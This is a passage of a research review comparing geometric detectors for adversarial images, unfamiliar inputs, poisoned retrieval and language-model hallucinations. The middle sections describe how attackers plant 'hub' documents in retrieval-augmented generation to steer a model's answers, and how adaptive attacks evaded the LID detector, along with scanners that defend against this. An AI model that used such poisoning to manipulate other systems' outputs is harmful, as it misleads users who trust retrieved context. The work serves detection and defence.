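| Fixed number of repeated steps | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Selected pixels only | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.865 | 0.951 |
| Optimization | 0.952 | 0.992 | 0.914 | 0.989 | 0.874 | 0.976 |

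LID did better in all 15 comparisons, by up to 0.27. It also outperformed an uncertainty score and a combination of that score with density. The uncertainty score measures how much the network's predictions vary when random parts of it are switched off, repeated 50 times.

These results come from detectors trained and tested on the same attack. When Ma and colleagues trained on single-step attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested on the optimization attack, the AUROC was 0.933 for LID and 0.912 for density, so LID's lead shrank from about 0.08 to 0.02. The uncertainty score did far worse on the attack with a fixed number of steps, with an AUROC of 0.03. That attack pushes images so far past the boundary between classes that the network classifies them with more confidence than normal images. A confidence score can therefore separate a new kind of failure from normal inputs but rank the two in the wrong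 order.

On CIFAR-10, LID separated attacked images from the others only in the later layers, and most clearly in the softmax layer, where the vector is the list of class probabilities. LID may therefore have been partly measuring unusual patterns in the classifier's confidence. Ma and colleagues did not compare LID with the simplest confidence score, maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the classifier's top choice.

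*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) compared local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) with a detector that combined kernel density and maximum softmax probability, using two networks, three datasets and four attacks. LID had the higher AUROC in 23 of the 24 cases, so it was not just a worse version of confidence. The paper did not test whether adding LID to that detector would improve its performance.

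Their own score, based on Mahalanobis distance, beat LID in 23 of the 24 cases. It was also better at detecting new attacks. On one network for CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), both scores had an AUROC of 0.97 against a repeated-step attack when the detectors were trained on that attack. When the detectors were trained only on single-step attacks, Mahalanobis distance still scored 0.96 against the repeated-step attack, but LID fell to 0.56. A density score can therefore work well, even though kernel density did poorly in the earlier experiments.

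### Stronger attacks

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it. Ma and colleagues tested an attack designed to fool the classifier while keeping LID low. It failed on every image when the detector used all the layers.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) soon showed, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, that attackers could circumvent the LID detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that it performed much worse on stronger versions of an attack it had previously detected well. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to about 0.83 and the share of attacked images it detected fell from 89% to about 40%, even though it had been trained on attacks of the same strength. Training on a mixture of weaker and stronger attacks did not help. The detector also did poorly on attacked images generated using a different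 network. On MNIST, it detected only about a third of the strongest of these images, which fooled the classifier nearly every time.

Ma and colleagues had written that LID was mainly meant to characterize adversarial examples, and that a pure defence would require stronger assumptions about the attacker. They had also used the attacks' default settings and described their results as preliminary. This fairly answers the criticism that LID makes a poor security system, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge it.

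It is a weaker answer to Lu and colleagues, who argue that LID also fails as a description of adversarial regions. If these regions generally had high dimension, the detector should have worked on stronger attacks too. An AUROC of 0.83 means that the geometry of attacked and normal images still differed, but the difference varied with the attack and was often too small to catch most of the attacked images without many false alarms.

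*GradID* (2025) tries to detect adversarial inputs using the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients instead of its hidden states. These gradients measure how the network's error would change if its weights changed.

### Why distance might beat confidence on unfamiliar images

Maximum softmax probability is the usual baseline for detecting unfamiliar images. It can miss them because softmax only compares the classes with one another. Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs places an image of a lorry far from both groups, but much further from the cats. Softmax may then give "dog" a probability near 1.

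Lee and colleagues instead score an image by the Mahalanobis distance from its hidden state to the nearest class mean. They compute the mean hidden state of each class from the training set, along with a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. The lorry gets a high score because it is far even from the dog mean.

They justify this by showing that if the hidden states of every class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given a hidden state has exactly the form of a softmax. They infer that the classes in a softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. Other distributions can give the same formula, so the inference is only suggestive. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) later ran a statistical test on a network's hidden states and rejected the Gaussian assumption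 for every class.

The score still worked well, at least on small images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899 and Mahalanobis distance had one of 0.939. Slightly adjusting each image and using a weighted combination of layers raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.991.

However, Lee and colleagues tuned the additions on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones from the same source as the test images. A real system would rarely have such examples. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, the AUROC was 0.955. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell further, from 0.984 to 0.844. Mahalanobis distance still beat maximum softmax probability in all 18 combinations of network and datasets, but much of its lead in the headline results came from tuning on the same kind of unfamiliar images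 used in the test.

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption. They scaled every hidden state to length 1 and used the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, with a threshold set using only familiar images. On CIFAR-10, their method's average AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images was 0.946, compared with 0.909 for maximum softmax probability and 0.865 for Mahalanobis distance.

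The results were less favourable on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Energy" in the table is another confidence score, which combines the raw class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities.

| Score | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
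| Energy | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Neighbour distance beat maximum softmax probability on average only because it did so well on textures, and it did worse on the other three datasets. It also averaged lower than the energy score. Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on both scene datasets because it scored unfamiliar images as more typical than familiar ones.

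Neighbour distance did better, averaging 0.91, on a network trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together. Sun and colleagues did not report maximum softmax probability or energy for that network, so it is unclear how much those confidence scores would also have improved.

### Results in recent benchmarks

Part of the inconsistency comes from vector length. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images had longer hidden states than unfamiliar ones, so the familiar images were farther apart and looked isolated. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that length also distorts Mahalanobis distance. In many models, images with short hidden states looked typical whether or not they were familiar.

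A more accurate classifier can be worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured what share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. It accepted 58.2% with a model that had 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 31.3% with a model that had 84.5% accuracy. Scaling the hidden states to length 1 consistently improved detection with Mahalanobis distance across 44 models, and the scaled version outperformed neighbour distance and other recent methods.

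How a network was trained also affects detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. No detector was best on every network. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard 76.2% tended to make detection slightly worse, more so for scores based on the network's output than for geometric ones. The size of geometric scores' advantage is hard to predict, however. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026), neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.946 on one network, against 0.757 for maximum softmax probability, but on another network the figures were 0.859 and 0.840.

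The ranking also depends on how unfamiliar the images are. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) compared Mahalanobis distance with maximum softmax probability on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Mahalanobis distance did better on 14 pairs with the full training data and on 10 with a small amount of it. The paper also cites evidence that maximum softmax probability can do better when the two datasets are very similar.

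Many benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from a different source, so a detector can score well by detecting differences in style. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by searching ImageNet itself, where they found 655 images that belonged to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Corrected versions of Mahalanobis distance were the best of 21 detectors for six of the eight classifiers they tested. But even in the best result for these classifiers, the detector accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The corrected versions' lead over the next-best detector was also small, at 2.1 percentage points for one classifier and 2.8 for another.

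The opposite error is to reject an input just because it looks unusual. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, includes a harder setting in which the detector must accept familiar classes even when the images have changed in other ways. All the methods struggled with it.

Outside image recognition, distance scores can fail almost completely. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that did not use labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance methods did best, but choosing the best one for each setting after seeing the results still gave a mean AUROC of only 0.553. Trained probes reached 0.554, so the vectors probably contained little of the necessary information. Still, discarding the inputs that a detector rated most unusual removed large errors somewhat more often than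 discarding inputs at random.

### From images to text

The same calculations can be applied to language models, since they need only vectors and distances. Some practical lessons should carry over too. Researchers should check whether the lengths of the hidden states affect the score, test detectors on kinds of failure that weren't in the training data, and make sure the good and bad cases don't come from visibly different sources.

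Researchers have adapted these scores to language models, but have had to find substitutes for the classes. A classifier learns to group its hidden states into a modest number of classes, so each class has a mean from which to measure distance. A language model's classes are its tokens, and its training doesn't directly group answers into true and false ones. A classifier will also always mislabel an image from outside its classes, whereas a language model may still answer an unfamiliar question correctly.

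Lack of access to training data is another difficulty. Sun and colleagues got almost the same results on ImageNet with a random 1% of the training images as with all of them. A reference set for a language model might therefore not need to include all the training data, but it would still need to be representative of it.

Ma and colleagues' argument for high LID also depends on an attacker being able to change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. A prompt can only be changed by whole tokens, and most hallucinations are wrong answers to ordinary questions, with no attacker involved. Expecting these answers to have a high LID therefore requires a different mechanism, such as the mixing of human and model text that Yin and colleagues propose.

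## Is hubness a sign of attack or error?

Hubness matters most in systems that act on lists of neighbours, such as document search, where an attacker can plant a hub on purpose.

### One document for many queries

Many applications of language models look up documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A separate encoder turns every document into an embedding in advance. It then embeds each user's query, and the system gives the language model the k documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. The model usually treats these documents as trusted context, so anyone who controls a highly ranked document can influence the answer.

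A hub ranks highly for many queries, including unrelated ones. Hubs can arise without an attacker, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that these natural hubs can bring irrelevant context into a model's answers. *HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test with 6,980 queries and 100,000 web passages. With one embedding method, 97% of the passages never appeared in any query's top ten. At least 30% had to be left out, because 6,980 lists of ten have only 69,800 places, but here fewer than 3,000 passages filled all of them.

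Planted hubs can be the top result for far more queries than natural hubs. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024), one planted image was the top result for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102. The gap varied a lot between settings. In a search for similar bird photographs, one model ranked the planted image first only about twice as often as the strongest natural hub.

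Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence designed for natural hubs. It lowers the similarity scores of items that rank highly for a bank of typical queries. Hubs aimed at all queries were the top result for 85% of queries without the defence and 0% with it. The defence did not stop hubs aimed at one concept. Those aimed at a cluster of related queries were still the top result for 95% of them, down from 100%. Typical queries seldom involve the targeted concept, so these hubs seldom rank highly for the query bank and the defence does little to lower their scores.

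### The Adversarial Hubness Detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) presents an open-source scanner, developed mainly at Cisco, that looks for planted hubs in a document collection. The scanner runs 10,000 sample queries and records the top 20 documents for each. Its main signal is the hub rate, the share of queries for which a document appears in the top 20, with extra weight for high ranks and close matches.

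The scanner converts the hub rate into a robust z-score. An ordinary z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean, but a planted hub inflates both the mean and the standard deviation and so partly hides itself. The robust version uses medians:

z = (hub rate − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the hub rates from their median. The conventional factor of 1.4826 makes the robust z-score match an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose nine documents have hub rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6%, and a planted one has a rate of 30%. The planted document's ordinary z-score is only 3.0. The median is 0.4% and the MAD is 0.1 percentage points, so the planted document's robust z-score is about 200. Habler and colleagues treat robust scores above 5 as suspicious.

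The scanner also measures cluster spread and stability. For cluster spread, it groups the queries by meaning and computes the entropy of a document's appearances over the groups, divided by the maximum possible entropy. A document that appears equally often in every group scores 1, and one that appears in a single group scores 0. For stability, it adds random noise to the queries and checks how many of the document's appearances remain. A document near the centre of the space should keep most of them, while an ordinary document should lose some to its competitors. The final score is a weighted sum in which the z-score has weight 1.0, cluster spread 0.3 and stability 0.2. The scanner has further signals for hubs aimed at one subject and hubs that cross between text and images.

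Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections of about 5,000 items each: food photographs (Food-101), everyday photographs (MS-COCO) and financial texts (FiQA). The scanner flagged a fixed number of top-scoring items.

| Collection | Planted hubs | Items flagged | Hubs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Food-101 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
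| MS-COCO | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| FiQA | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Ten false alarms among 5,000 items is a rate of 0.2%. However, a scanner that always flags a fixed number of items raises only false alarms when there is no attack. If it were set to flag 0.1% of items, someone with a million documents would have 1,000 to check.

Most of the detection came from the hub rate. On Food-101, when the scanner flagged ten items, the hub rate alone found eight of the ten hubs, and adding cluster spread found all ten. The full detector found nine, so the remaining signals did not help in that test. Stability distinguished two kinds of planted hub, since noise changed how often the stronger kind appeared by less than 4% and how often a cruder kind appeared by up to 68%.

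Habler and colleagues tested only attacks that made no attempt to evade the scanner, and they leave attackers who adapt to it for future work. The z-score had an AUROC of 1.0 when planted items made up 2% or less of the collection. At 30%, the AUROC ranged from 1.0 for MS-COCO down to 0.62 for a collection of computer code, because so many hubs shift the median.

### How unusual is a planted hub?

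Habler and colleagues write that planted hubs appear for 20 to 50% of queries or more, compared with an expected 2 to 5% for normal documents. They give no data for the 2 to 5% range, which is too high to be an average. Each query retrieves k of the N documents in a collection, so a document appears for k/N of queries on average. With k = 20, that is 0.4% in a collection of 5,000 documents and 0.002% in a collection of a million. The average reaches 2% only if the collection has 1,000 documents. How a fixed threshold such as 5% compares with the average therefore depends on the size of the collection.

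The same difficulty affects their check on real data. They scanned a million web passages from the MS MARCO collection without planting anything, and 99.9% scored 5.0 or less. Planted hubs in the collections of 5,000 items had scored between 13 and 17, so Habler and colleagues suggest investigating anything above 10. If the larger scan also used 10,000 queries, it could return at most 200,000 different passages, and at least 80% of the million never appeared. The median and the MAD would then both be 0, and the robust z-score would be undefined without some adjustment. Scores from the two scans may therefore not be on the same scale.

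Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, compare planted and natural hubs within one collection of 100,000 documents. Before a document enters the collection, they score it by the share of 5,571 test queries for which it would reach the top ten. They flag documents that score above 0.07%, or about four queries, a threshold set so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. In the main test, this method flagged every planted hub and only 1.1% of definitions and overviews, which one might expect to match many queries. But it also flagged 86% of natural hubs, defined as the 1% of documents that appeared most often, and 94% of them in a second collection.

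A hub rate above this threshold therefore shows that a document is a hub, but not that it was planted, and Pathak and Sharma conclude that someone must also check where a flagged document came from. A higher threshold would help distinguish natural hubs from the broadest attacks, but not from narrow ones. Only about one natural hub in a hundred appeared for more than 0.29% of queries, so a threshold of 1% would clear nearly all of them and still catch a planted hub that appears for 20% of queries. But if queries were spread evenly over 500 topics, a document that appeared for every query on only one topic would have a hub rate of 0.2%, within the range of natural hubs.

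The two studies disagree about whether to look for such narrow hubs topic by topic. Habler and colleagues mixed ten hubs aimed at one subject with 15 harmless hubs that had a wider reach. The ten items their scanner flagged included none of the targeted hubs, although its AUROC was 0.995. It found all ten when it used only queries on the targeted subject. Pathak and Sharma found that checking each topic separately added nothing with any of five encoders. In most of them, queries on different topics point in similar directions, so a document close to one topic's queries tends to be fairly close to the others. Pathak and Sharma expect exceptions where a topic is isolated from the rest.

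Part of the disagreement comes from how each study chose what to flag. Habler and colleagues limited the number of items they flagged, so harmless hubs could crowd out the targeted ones. Pathak and Sharma flagged everything above a low threshold, which even a hub confined to one topic out of 500 could exceed.

### Hubs in next-token prediction

Hubs also arise inside language models, where no attacker plants them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them in five open models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, using 50,000 short extracts each from books, Wikipedia and a general text collection called Pile10k. They compared each text's final hidden state with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, as the model itself does to compute next-token probabilities. They also compared the hidden states of different texts with each other, and the vectors of different tokens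 with each other. Researchers make these last two comparisons when they analyze a model, but the model itself does not make them.

For next-token prediction, Nielsen and colleagues define the distance between a text and a token as 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. They prove that these distances do not all become alike as the dimension rises, so the usual cause of meaningless hubs is absent. With v tokens in the vocabulary, the probabilities sum to 1, so the mean distance is 1 − 1/v whatever the dimension. The variance of the distances is the average squared difference between p and 1/v, which is 0 only if every token is equally likely. With four tokens and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the distances are 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the most likely token is clearly the nearest.

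Hubs still arise because some tokens are so common. For every model and source, at least one token was among the ten most likely for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 extracts. When Pythia, one of the five models, was given text from Pile10k, the k-occurrence of its hubs had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the frequency of the tokens in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with their frequency in books. So the model was adjusting to the kind of text it was given, not just repeating a fixed list of common words. The correlation was weaker early in training, so the model had learned to make this adjustment.

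Predictions of hub tokens were correct more often than other predictions for all five models and all three sources, which rules out a simple link between hubs and wrong predictions. On Pile10k, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. However, this is accuracy at continuing existing text, and tokens such as "the" and "and" carry few facts, so we can infer little from it about whether an answer is true.

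In other models, concentrated predictions can be a sign of error. CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, classifies an image by finding the class description with the closest embedding. Its image and text embeddings form separate groups, and researchers have tried to improve the model by moving the groups closer together. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama et al., 2026) found that taking this too far concentrates predictions on a few classes and reduces accuracy, because some classes get a higher score whatever the image shows. Across ten datasets, the estimated size of this advantage had an average rank correlation of 0.78 with the number of previously correct predictions that changed to the favoured class.

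Nothing about the images justified the extra predictions, whereas in next-token prediction "the" really is a common next word. Sato and colleagues also distinguish this effect from hubness among neighbours in an embedding space, so it is not evidence that such hubs cause errors.

### Hubs among hidden states

Nielsen and colleagues found less useful hubs when they compared hidden states with each other and token vectors with each other, two comparisons that models do not make themselves. Among hidden states, the hubs were neighbours of texts with quite different meanings. Among token vectors, most hubs were junk, such as control characters and long runs of spaces.

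Some junk tokens do cause failures. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) recounts how Rumbelow and Watkins found "glitch tokens" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. These tokens lay near the centre of the embedding space, and the models could not repeat them correctly. Points near the centre are often hubs, so some glitch tokens may be hubs too. But closeness to the centre does not measure k-occurrence, and the usual explanation for glitch tokens is that they were too rare in the training data.

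No published study appears to have tested whether the hubness of a prompt's hidden state predicts hallucinations or successful jailbreaks. The closest is *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, by Broadwater and Broadwater (2026). They used a separate encoder and looked for prompts that only occasionally lead to unsafe answers. They gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small models five times each. They then collected another 150 answers per prompt, and a third model labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe answers to 4,923 of the prompts in the first five attempts, but it gave at least one to 790 of these in the later 150.

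To predict hidden failures, Broadwater and Broadwater linked each prompt to its 20 nearest neighbours and trained a classifier on features of the resulting network. One feature was the prompt's number of links, which is closely related to its k-occurrence. Among the tenth of prompts that the classifier ranked as riskiest, hidden failures were 1.91 times as common as average for Qwen and 1.36 times for Gemma 3n E4B. A classifier that used the embeddings themselves did better, at 2.44 and 1.73 times. The network features also included information about the benchmark's categories, so the first classifier's results don't show how well hubness alone predicts hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater did not compare these predictions with ones based on the models' confidence.

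### A test of hubness as a predictor

A direct test would record a model's hidden states, at a layer and token position chosen in advance, for new prompts and a separate reference set. Researchers would count how many reference prompts have each new prompt among their k nearest neighbours. They would then compare the counts for true and false answers or, for jailbreaks, for successful and failed attacks. Comparing jailbreaks with harmless prompts would test only whether the counts differ between attacks and harmless prompts.

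They would also have to say beforehand whether hubs or anti-hubs count as a warning. A hub might be a vague prompt that resembles everything, while an anti-hub might be an unfamiliar one. *CFOF* (2019), a paper on detecting outliers, describes a practical problem with using anti-hubs. In high dimensions, most points have very low counts, so a score based on low counts gives most of them the same value. *CFOF* instead fixes the count and finds how large k must be for a point to reach it, which breaks many of the ties.

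Anti-hubs also tend to be far from other points, so the test should include a plain distance score, the prompt's length and the norm of its hidden state. It should then add hubness to a predictor that already uses confidence scores and measure the gain on datasets not used for fitting. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) made this kind of comparison with hidden states. Adding them to a strong predictor based on the models' outputs raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Gains from a single hubness score could well be as small, and detecting them would take a large test. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01. Scoring the same answers with and without hubness would reduce the noise in the difference, but a gain of 0.004 would still be easy to miss.

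## Do false answers have a higher local intrinsic dimension?

For LID, unlike hubness, several groups have compared true and false answers directly. Yin and colleagues did so first, in 2024, and found that false answers tended to have a higher LID. Later tests on newer models found little or no difference.

### The first test

Yin and colleagues tested two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the models had to recall facts from memory, while CoQA and TydiQA supply a passage that contains the answer. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the dataset's own answer was at least 0.5. By this rule, the 7B model was right on 66% of TriviaQA questions but only 26% of HotpotQA questions.

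They estimated each answer's LID from its last-token hidden state, using 500 neighbours from the same dataset's 2,000 answers. The neighbours included both true and false answers, so the method needed no labels.

The averages fitted Yin and colleagues' hypothesis that mixing human and model text gives false answers a higher LID. With the plain maximum likelihood estimator, the average LID was 9.4 for true answers and 12.4 for false ones on TriviaQA, and 14.5 and 16.6 on CoQA. The table below shows the AUROCs for LID as a detector of false answers. The "No examples" column gives the average over all four datasets, with prompts that contained only the question and any passage. The other columns are for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with prompts that also contained five worked examples.

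| Score | 7B, no examples | 13B, no examples | 7B, TriviaQA, five examples | 13B, TriviaQA, five examples | 7B, HotpotQA, five examples | 13B, HotpotQA, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (GeoMLE) | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.729 | 0.769 |
| LID (maximum likelihood) | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.777 | 0.731 | 0.758 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.728 | 0.781 |
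| Predictive entropy | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.768 | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.765 |
| Trained probe | 0.614 | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.699 | 0.599 | 0.621 |
| P(True) | 0.540 | 0.576 | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.593 | 0.581 |

Without examples, the GeoMLE version of LID had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, by 0.052 with the smaller model and 0.028 with the larger one. With five examples the two were nearly tied, and semantic entropy did better with the 13B model on HotpotQA. An AUROC of about 0.75 from 2,000 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so most of the differences with five examples are too small to mean much.

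LID's lead therefore depended mainly on how well the confidence scores performed. On TriviaQA with the 7B model, adding examples raised semantic entropy's score from 0.718 to 0.781 but LID's only from 0.771 to 0.791. Examples show the model what form an answer should take, so uncertainty about phrasing may affect its probabilities less. Yin and colleagues present LID's stability as an advantage, and it would be one for a user who cannot tune the prompt. LID also needs only one answer to each question, while semantic entropy needed ten, so LID could be worth using even if the two performed equally well.

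Yin and colleagues took the probe's poor performance as a sign that a direction for truth in the hidden states can be hard to find. The later results below suggest that the problem was the probe itself, since better probes far outperformed LID.

### What the score was picking up

Yin and colleagues looked for direct evidence that mixing raises LID. On TriviaQA, they compared the model's false answers with the dataset's correct answers to the same questions. The correct answers had a lower average LID at every token position, and only theirs dropped sharply near the end. However, people wrote the correct answers and the model wrote the false ones. The reference set also consisted of correct answers. The gap could therefore come from who wrote the text, so it does not show that a model's true answers differ in LID from its false ones.

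In a second test, Yin and colleagues gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. When asked who starred in the Flint films, the model on its own answered John Cusack. When it had to continue from "James", it wrote "James Garner" instead of the correct answer, James Coburn. The LID at the last token was 4.79 for Coburn, 5.05 for Cusack and 6.98 for Garner. In all five printed examples, the answer that combined a correct first half with the model's continuation had the highest last-token LID.

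Four of those five mixed answers are also false, so they can't be used to separate the effect of mixing from the effect of error. The fifth is nearly right. Asked what Whitcomb Judson invented, the model continued "ZIP" as "ZIP PER1", which had an LID of 9.05, while its own false answer, "The sewing machine", had an LID of 7.49. This suggests that mixing, or perhaps just garbled text, can raise LID even when the answer is close to correct. A detector based on that effect would flag odd answers whether or not they were false.

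About 200 neighbours were enough for LID to match the best entropy score, but it did best with nearly the whole dataset, so it is doubtful that the signal was local. With so many neighbours, the LID formula mostly measures how far an answer lies from the rest of the set, relative to the set's spread. Suppose an ordinary answer is 15 units from most of the others and 20 from the farthest, while an outlying answer is 25 from most and 30 from the farthest. Their LID estimates are about 1/ln(20/15) = 3.5 and 1/ln(30/25) = 5.5. The outlier scores higher even though the example assumes nothing about the number of directions in which nearby points vary.

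The results with neighbours from other datasets also suggest that the score doesn't depend on fine structure around each answer. Yin and colleagues tried all twelve pairings of one dataset's answers with another dataset's neighbours. The AUROC fell in nine of them, by at most 0.039, and rose in three, by at most 0.017. If the fine structure mattered, replacing all of an answer's neighbours with answers to a different kind of question should have lowered the AUROC more.

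On HotpotQA, false answers had higher LIDs (AUROC 0.708) even though they made up about three quarters of the 7B model's answers, so the higher LIDs were not simply a result of false answers being rarer. True answers may lie closer together than false ones. A plain distance score could also detect that pattern, but Yin and colleagues did not compare LID with one.

### A retest on newer models

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) included LID as a baseline in a larger comparison. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five question-answering datasets, each with 7,405 to 10,000 test questions. Yin and colleagues had also used three of these datasets (CoQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA). An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the dataset's answer; otherwise, another language model judged it.

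The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five datasets. For the columns marked "first sentence", Wang and colleagues repeated the test using only the first sentence of each answer.

| Score | Llama, full answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, full answer | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
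| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Trained probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

On TriviaQA, LID scored 0.499 with Llama and 0.497 with Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771 on that dataset with the 7B model. LID did best on PsiloQA, which supplies a passage with each question, scoring 0.599 with Llama and 0.645 with Mistral. The test sets are too large for chance to explain the gap between the two studies.

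Other detectors also did badly on Llama's full answers. Semantic entropy scored almost exactly the same as LID, and predictive entropy scored 0.360 on PsiloQA, which means it tended to rate false answers as more reliable than true ones. Something about the set-up could explain why most detectors that don't use labels did badly here, but the results for first sentences make that explanation much less plausible for LID.

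### Noise after the answer

Llama often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit, while Mistral usually stopped after one sentence. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", described both men as American and concluded that the answer was yes. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, it named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Llama's last token was therefore often part of a digression or a half-finished sentence, and the hidden state at that token may have carried less information about the answer.

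Wang and colleagues dealt with this by measuring local intrinsic dimension at the end of the answer's first sentence. A simple program finds the first full stop, ignoring those in decimals, ellipses, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr.", and discards everything after it. Earlier work had found that the tokens of the exact answer are the best place to measure, but locating them requires knowing the correct answer. Cutting after the first sentence is a simple approximation, since models usually state their answer early.

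Truncating answers to their first sentence helped every method that Wang and colleagues tried, especially with Llama. But it raised LID's average by only 0.054 with Llama and 0.005 with Mistral, compared with 0.182 and 0.082 for predictive entropy. Removing the noise therefore widened predictive entropy's lead over LID, to 0.180 with Llama and 0.193 with Mistral.

Another of their results suggests why. After truncation, true and false answers formed more distinct groups. On PsiloQA, Llama's silhouette score, which compares an answer's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, rose from 0.012 to 0.261 (1 would be perfect separation). But the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at the chosen layer barely changed, so most of the information about truth was probably in where the answers lay, not in how many directions they varied.

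### Labels and models

Yin and colleagues' overlap rule can reject correct but wordy answers, which might have favored LID. They checked this on TriviaQA and CoQA by lowering the ROUGE-L threshold to 0.3 and, separately, by asking another model whether the dataset's answer entails the generated answer. LID still led in both checks. On CoQA, for example, it scored 0.735 under the entailment rule, compared with 0.666 for semantic entropy.

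The entailment check is less independent than it looks, however, because it also tends to reject answers for adding detail. If the dataset's answer is "James Coburn" and the model writes "James Coburn, in 1966", the dataset's answer does not entail the model's because it doesn't include the year. A language model judging correctness, as in the retest, could accept such answers. The labels could therefore still be causing the difference, and relabelling the original Llama-2 answers with the newer judge would test this directly.

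The models differed too. Yin and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary tests with Llama and OPT, two older families, but the retest used models further trained to follow instructions. Such training changes LID. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 756 tasks for 3,000 steps, its average LID tended to rise along with its accuracy on TriviaQA and TydiQA, and dips in one tended to coincide with dips in the other. A higher LID therefore went with better performance across versions of the model, but with errors across answers from a single version. These findings are compatible, but a threshold set on one version of a model might fail on the next.

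Li and colleagues found in their benchmark that a detector's effectiveness depends on both the model and the type of task, so a detector that works on Llama-2 may well fail on Llama-3.1. If that happened here, it is a serious weakness in LID, because its appeal was that it needed no labels and no adjustment to each new task.

### Choosing a layer by its dimension

The choice of layer may also explain part of LID's shortfall. Wang and colleagues followed the original rule and measured LID just after the layer where it was highest. They report a relatively large gap between its AUROC there and its AUROC at the best layer.

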